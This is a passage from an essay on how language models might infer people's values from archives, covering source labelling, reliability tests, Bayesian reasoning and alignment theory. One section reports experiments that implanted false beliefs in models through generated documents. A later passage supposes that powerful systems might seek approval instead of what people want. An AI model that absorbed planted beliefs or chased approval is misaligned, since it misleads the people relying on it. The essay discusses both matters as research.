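A label can also go into the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each document's web address in front of it during training. A user can then put an address in a prompt to steer the model towards the kind of text found on that site. The labels add negligible computation and can reduce the total needed for training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average test score of one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training.

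A researcher studying values would want labels that also give each text's author, date and intended audience, and whether it is fiction. The researcher could then compare what the model predicts after "ministry press release" with what it predicts after "private letter". Historical language models allow a similar comparison between dates.

Labelling each training document with its original source is the hard part. If a gardening forum reprints a ministry's script praising a grain seizure, the URL identifies only the forum, and the model will learn that gardeners praise the seizure.

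A correct label may not stop a model from absorbing a text's content either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, and usually defended it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. Documents openly marked as false still implanted the claim, although the model could spot the disclaimer when asked. Ordinary training data is much less concentrated, and the experiments tested facts, not values. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that labelling a revenge tale as a novel would stop a model from absorbing the narrator's morals.

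It is hard to check whether a label has worked just by questioning the model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. For some facts, a model answered correctly when asked, but its choices in the game still shifted towards the false answer. A model might likewise correctly say whose opinion a text expresses while that opinion still influences its decisions.

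### Asking a model to judge its sources

The remaining option is to have the model consider a document's origin before using it. This can fail if the model misjudges a source's reliability, or if it judges correctly but doesn't act on its judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found that the second failure was common. They gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. Each document was labelled with a source and written in the style of an encyclopedia, newspaper, fan fiction or anonymous rant. In one test, the only relevant document might be fan fiction in which a character recalls an agency's budget, so the right response was "I don't know". Every model answered wrongly more than 35%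 of the time, and most almost always repeated the invented figure, although all of them could identify the better sources when asked. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the story, and those that reasoned step by step before answering also did better. Today's models may well improve on all of these 2025 results.

Language models are particularly vulnerable to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from different sources. The models generally preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and a newspaper to an individual. But when the same social media user's statement appeared twice, they switched to that user's version. When a single copy was attributed to two different users, the models mostly kept to the government's version. Repeated text affected them much more than the number of people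 behind it.

Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping most of the model's original preferences. Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, which may have made the models look worse than they are. Even the original preference for government sources, however, is a poor starting point for studying propaganda.

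Models also have trouble using an exact statement of reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor suggests an answer to a question with four options. If the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, the likelihood ratio in favour of its suggestion is

r / ((1 − r) / 3)

When r is 25%, the ratio is 1 and the suggestion gives no evidence for or against the suggested answer. When r is 5%, the ratio is about 0.16, so the suggestion is evidence against that answer, and when r is 0%, it rules the answer out. Yet both models in this test moved towards the suggested answer when r was 25%, and even when it was 0%.

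The response varies greatly between models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models went along with a wrong answer when the prompt described its source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time:

| Model family | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

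Gemma responded strongly to the stated reliability, while Qwen followed the wrong answer about a quarter of the time whatever the prompt said. Gemma's 58.6% is not necessarily a fault, since it can be sensible to follow a source that is usually right.

*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which a model rated the trustworthiness of the documents it had found before rewriting its answers. Its score on a test of truthfulness rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

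Satire is harder still, because a joke can look like news and its source may also publish serious articles. Ahdritz and Kleiman recall that Google's search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, apparently after treating a Reddit joke and an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as fact. *WISE* (2025) calls the recognition of satirical news an open problem. *Phare* (2025) tests for it by asking a model a question that has a satirical answer and checking whether the model repeats that answer as fact. A model could pass using only the fact that rocks are not food, and still be unable to identify what the satirist was attacking.

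These tests mostly measure whether a model discounts a bad source when answering a factual question. Inferring values takes more than this, because a source that is worthless on one question can be useful on another. A suitable test would show a model the grain poster with and without the ministry's name. Learning that the ministry wrote the poster should make the model more confident that the regime thinks the townspeople care about children, but no more confident that the regime itself does.

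## Combining the evidence, testing the result and deciding how far to act on it

Suppose a historian wants to know whether the people of the port town prized public learning, in the sense of caring that everybody, and not only their own children, could get an education. Few towns of the period did, so the historian starts at odds of 1 to 4, which is 20%. The archive holds four kinds of evidence, to which the historian gives these invented likelihood ratios:

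| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Household accounts | 4 | Families gave money to a free school when they could have kept it |
| Fiction | 1.5 | Self-taught characters do well in local novels, but also in novels from elsewhere |
| Library building | 3 | A library open to everybody stands on an expensive site |
| Official proclamations | 1 | The governor would have praised learning in any case |

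The odds after all the evidence are

1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 3 × 1 = 4.5

or 4.5 to 1, which is 82%. The proclamations change nothing, however many there are.

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. Suppose one rich shipowner paid for the library, and the surviving accounts are his. Anyone who had seen in them how much he gave to the school would expect him to build a library too, whatever his neighbours thought. The building then adds no further evidence, so its ratio falls to 1, which lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1 and the result to 60%.

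Even 60% may be too high, because one shipowner's accounts are weaker evidence about a town than the accounts of many families. If the shipowner's accounts have a ratio of 2 instead of 4, the result is 43%. A single fact about who paid would then have changed a fairly confident conclusion into one that is more likely wrong than right.

The starting odds matter as well. The original four ratios multiply to 18, which takes a reader who began at 50% to 95%, and one who began at 5% to only 49%. If a historian publishes the ratios and the reasons for them, readers can apply their own starting odds.

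All these ratios are somebody's judgement, so the final percentage can look more exact than it is. If the method is sound, conclusions rated at 82% should be right about 82% of the time. To test this, researchers need cases where they can check the answer.

### Predicting choices the machine has not seen

One test is to hide some of a person's choices, infer their values from the rest, and predict the hidden ones. The method fails if its predictions are no better than those of a crude rule, such as "everyone buys whatever is cheapest".

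How hard the test is depends on which records the researchers hide. If the cloth merchant's quarterly gifts came from a standing order, anyone could predict the fourth from the other three without knowing why he gave. Hiding the years when the price of schoolbooks doubled, or all the accounts of one family, would be a harder test. The Chronologic questions test predictions of how people wrote, which is different from predicting their choices.

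Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with 624 simulated airline passengers. Each passenger had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a language model saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which the passenger had chosen. The researchers tested how well it could predict the passenger's choices from 100 new sets of three flights. They compared the models with people and with an exact Bayesian calculation:

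| Predictor | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

The Bayesian calculation shows that the best achievable score on the test is 81%, because five choices do not fully determine what a passenger wants. Llama's final score of 58% is well above chance, but the calculation did as well after only one choice.

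Most of the models learned little after the first round, and 30 rounds did not help much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Gemma improved to 76% when the researchers trained it to imitate the Bayesian calculation, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds, but only to 61% when they trained it on the passengers' actual choices. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that imitating good guesses could teach a model to stay uncertain when it has little evidence. If the same is true of archives, a machine might learn more from a careful historian's provisional judgements than from a list of correct answers.

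Inferring values from an archive is much harder than this task, in which the simulated passengers never made mistakes or lied and the models could see every flight on offer. A prediction test also can't rule out the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because those explanations predict the same behaviour as the true ones. Failing such a test is therefore a reason to reject a theory of what people value, but passing it is not enough to establish the theory.

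### Comparing the inference with living people

Researchers could also give a machine the novels, houses and shopping records of a living population, but no surveys, have it infer what those people value, then compare its conclusions with what they say and do. Suppose the machine estimates that 80% of a town values public learning, but only 40% say so in a survey and few vote for a library tax. The error probably arose because teachers wrote most of the novels. Researchers need to check behaviour as well as survey answers because people may misreport their views, a problem that pollsters use list experiments to reduce.

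Some recent studies have run an easier version, which tests what language models have already absorbed about countries. Even these results mean little without a baseline. When Daryani and colleagues plotted countries on two scales of values, the average country lay 0.40 units from the centre, so guessing the centre for every country would give an average error of about 0.40. The four models did clearly better when told which country to describe, with average errors of 0.15 to 0.24. When the prompt named no country, their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 from the true positions, which is worse than guessing the centre. Accuracy also varied widely between countries, from an average error of 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

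Neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, so geographical distance is another baseline. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in three models' internal representations with the distances between the same countries in the World Values Survey. The correlations were 0.52 for Qwen, 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Gemma. Geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25, so Gemma barely beat the baseline. Llama and Gemma both scored above 0.5 when the researchers used whichever stage of processing fitted the survey best, but this is a less demanding test because some stage is likely to fit well by chance.

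The models' training data may also have included the survey results, which are public. A stricter test would use questions whose answers nobody had published when the models were trained.

*Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) describes another way to obtain a known answer. The researchers generated stories in which four or five characters talk to one another, and built five values from surveys into each story. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote any speech that stated a value openly, so that a reader has to infer it. This design makes scoring easy, but the stories express values the way a language model would, so a machine could recover all five and still misread a case like the ferryman who weeps for the drowned captain.

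### Giving separate analysts different evidence

The historian could give the accounts to one analyst, the novels to another and the buildings to a third, and have each write down a conclusion before they talk. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. When they agree, they are right 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%, of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, the same as one analyst alone.

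Three copies of one language model are likely to resemble the second case, even if each sees different documents, because they share the model's assumptions about such towns. Using different models helps only partly, since developers train them on much of the same text. A useful check is to ask each analyst what the town valued before providing any documents. If all three already answer that it prized learning, their later agreement is weak evidence.

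*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) describes a similarly structured experiment that adapts language models to ten cultural settings using survey answers, Wikipedia articles or short scenarios about everyday norms. Researchers could compare models adapted in these ways to see whether a conclusion about, say, Greece depends on the kind of evidence used. But the models still share their original training.

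Disagreement between analysts can be as useful as agreement. British and American analysts of German broadcasts reached different views about North Africa in 1942 because only the British were looking for signs of worry about a landing there. If one analyst concludes from a town's accounts that its people loved learning, and another who studies its buildings does not, the historian has a reason to ask who kept the accounts.

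### Checking whether any evidence could have changed the answer

A historian who takes a library as a sign that people loved learning, and its absence as a sign that they loved learning so much that they kept books at home, will reach the same conclusion whatever the town built. Bayes' rule does not allow this. Suppose 60% of towns that prized public learning built a library, compared with 20% of other towns. From a starting point of 20%, finding a library raises the probability to 43%, and finding none lowers it to 11%. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the starting point:

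0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 20%

If finding a library would raise the estimate, finding none must lower it. Before opening a box of documents, historians can hold themselves to this by writing down what they would expect to find if they were wrong.

With a machine, researchers can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. They could replace the port's accounts with those of a town that closed its school. If the answer is still 82%, it came from an assumption about towns of that period rather than from the accounts.

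Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) did this with the flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They measured how often three versions of Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian calculation. The version trained to imitate the calculation matched it 84% of the time, the version trained on passengers' actual choices 69%, and the untrained version about a third of the time, which is chance.

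The researchers then altered the evidence. Changing the order of a passenger's earlier choices should make no difference, and it made no significant difference to either trained version. Replacing one of the five choices with a random one also had little effect, but replacing three made both trained versions agree less with the calculation. The researchers had expected this, because the evidence is then much more ambiguous. The untrained version stayed near chance throughout. It would have looked as steady as the others on the reordering test alone, so a good test must also include changes that should affect the result.

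Daryani and colleagues used a related check to test whether models can identify when a country's values changed. They compared each movement a model predicted with the country's real movement in the same years, then shuffled the model's movements between periods and compared them again. Shuffling should make the match worse if the model had the timing right. It clearly did for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it did for Claude Opus 4.8 by a margin barely distinguishable from chance. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.6-Plus, although GPT-5.5 passed in the 14 countries with the most surveys. Most countries had moved in the same general direction over the whole period, so a model could appear accurate by predicting that trend for all of them.

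### From what people valued to what a machine should do

Even if the historian's conclusion passes all these tests, it is still only a fact about what people valued. Historical records contain slavery and cruelty, along with condemnation of both. The port's archive might hold both a bill of sale for a family and a petition calling the trade a crime. An accurate machine would learn that some people wanted slaves and that others wanted slavery to end, but it would still need a way to decide what to do.

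Russell's answer is that the machine should learn everyone's preferences and weigh them. Learning what a slave owner wanted would not make the machine want it too, because its objective also includes the preferences of the people he enslaved. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sets out the usual theoretical argument for weighing, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and so do the machine's. Suppose also that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The number it gives to an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the numbers that people give to it:

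U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi proposed that all the weights should be equal. Suppose a town has 90 free people, who each gain 1 from slavery, and 10 enslaved people, who each lose 20. The sum is 90 − 200 = −110, so the machine rejects slavery. But if it learned about the enslaved people only from their owners' records, it might put their loss at 5 each. The sum would then be 90 − 50 = +40, and the machine would approve slavery. A rule against counting anyone's wish to see others suffer would not prevent this mistake, because the owners may have wanted only cheap labour.

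Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They regard preferences as evidence of people's values, but don't think a machine should aim to satisfy those preferences. People adapt their preferences to what is available, so someone who has lived under oppression may ask for very little. In their view, the machine should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated or could agree on. A medical assistant and a self-driving car would therefore have different norms. Stricter versions of this view require norms that nobody could reasonably reject. An enslaved person could reasonably reject slavery however many others gained from it, so the machine would not need to estimate how much anyone gained or lost.

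Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object on practical grounds to a single machine that weighs everybody's preferences. The calculation would be intractable, no developer has a strong incentive to build an impartial system, and whoever controlled it would have immense power.

The obvious objection to the norm-based view is that real agreements leave out the powerless. In a slave-owning town, only free people would have negotiated the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that a machine could instead follow the norms people would have agreed to under fair conditions, but somebody must then work out what those norms are. Another objection is that people may fail to agree. The reply is that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome, and that a system that affects only its own user needs no general agreement.

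Another position is to ask living people what they value and use records only as a starting point, as Russell's scheme partly does. This suits a machine that has to serve the living, and it prevents a past majority from outvoting them. But in a slave-owning town, most of the people a machine was likely to ask would have defended slavery, while the petition in the archive condemned it. Records can therefore be useful both as evidence of popular opinion and for their arguments, which living people can consider.

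Weighing preferences also requires comparing how strongly different people feel. This is hard to infer from their choices, and impossible if they left no record of their choices. That is a good reason to let norms, such as a ban on slavery, limit what a machine may do based on historical evidence, even if it weighs preferences when the stakes are small.

Most alignment research adopts the preference-based view without defending it. In their August 2026 review, Smart and colleagues found that 87% of papers relied on maximising utility, a numerical score for how well an outcome satisfies preferences, while only 9% treated values as principles. Their figure for papers that left values undefined is approximate, because pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 75% of the time.

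An earlier review found similar problems in a different sample. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) examined 172 papers from a search covering work up to November 2023. They found that definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing, even though they had screened for papers that attempted one. They propose treating alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, in which values may change. One person did all the coding, so nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted the material the same way.

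### Whether understanding was the hard part

A swindler may understand that a merchant loves his daughter and use this to rob him. A machine could also infer people's values correctly and not care about them. Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains once a machine understands what people value.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that part of the problem had turned out easier than expected by some prominent researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), especially its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI studies risks from advanced AI. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, somebody wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it. The wish left out that she should be alive and unhurt. Human wishes have so many such unstated conditions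 that writing them all down seems hopeless.

Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argued that people could now ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. MIRI had described the lack of such a function as a serious difficulty, so he thought its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand people, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

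Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was giving the machine the goal of doing it. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them harder to instil in a machine. Shaping a machine's preferences is already unreliable, and it becomes more dangerous when developers are aiming for a complicated set of values instead of one simple goal.

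Another participant compared asking GPT-4 what is good with dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers. That is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger is slower than an advanced machine and lacks the context of its decisions, whereas developers could build a language model into the machine to assess every plan.

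Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would last in much more powerful systems. Such a system might care about other things as well, or learn to seek approval instead of what people want. It might also search so hard for plans rated highly by its model of human values that it finds strange ones the model gets wrong, even if the model is right about nearly all ordinary plans.

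Barnett was right that a model people can consult is more useful than a machine whose knowledge they can't access, and models have become much more capable since he wrote. But this does not give a machine the motive to use its knowledge well, as his critics correctly argued. Neither argument settles how well a machine can infer values from archives. GPT-4 gave good answers to ordinary moral questions that living people discuss at length, not to questions about the wishes of a cook who left only a shelf and a stool.

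A machine can fail to use information it has about people, even when its motives are not in question. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the version of Gemma trained on passengers' actual choices held more information about their preferences in its internal states than its recommendations reflected. Researchers therefore have to test what a machine does as well as what information it has about people.

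### When to stop inferring and ask

Suppose the port's present council asks a machine whether to turn the old market hall into a public library. The machine's estimate that the town once prized public learning is 82%. But suppose such a value survives to the present with probability 0.7, and a town that lacked it has since acquired it with probability 0.3. The probability that the living residents prize public learning is then

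0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.63

Suppose a library is worth 10 to the town if residents want it and −20 if they do not, and leaving the hall alone is worth 0. Building without asking has an expected value of 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 20 = −1.1, so the council should not do it. If the machine had used the 82% that applies to the dead, it would have calculated +4.6 and recommended building.

Suppose a survey costs 1 and correctly shows whether residents want the library. The council would then build only if they do, for an expected value of 0.63 × 10 − 1 = 5.3, so the machine should stop reading and advise the council to run the survey. If the decision were which book to put in the town hall window, where a mistake would lose only 0.1, the survey would cost more than it could save.

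Asking is also better when further reading cannot help. One conversation with a resident might change the estimate substantially even when another thousand proclamations would not. The case for asking is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the affected people's ancestors left few records.

A machine can choose questions whose answers are likely to be informative. In the method described in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), a language model suggests questions and predicts how a person might answer each one. The method uses these predictions to choose among the questions, then updates the probabilities after each reply. "Do you value learning?" would be a poor question for the port's residents, because nearly everyone would say yes. Their answers would differ more if the machine asked, "Would you pay a higher tax for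 a library if it meant losing the market hall?" Questions take up people's time, so the machine should stop asking when no likely answer would change its advice.

Some people will be afraid to answer honestly, and others will not know what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a choice is hard because the options are not clearly comparable, a good assistant should help people understand it and leave the decision to them. The machine could tell the council what the market hall has meant to the town, how certain that conclusion is, and whose accounts survived. Nobody can ask the shipowner's neighbours whether they wanted his library, so unless more turns up in the archive, that estimate should stay at 60% or below.
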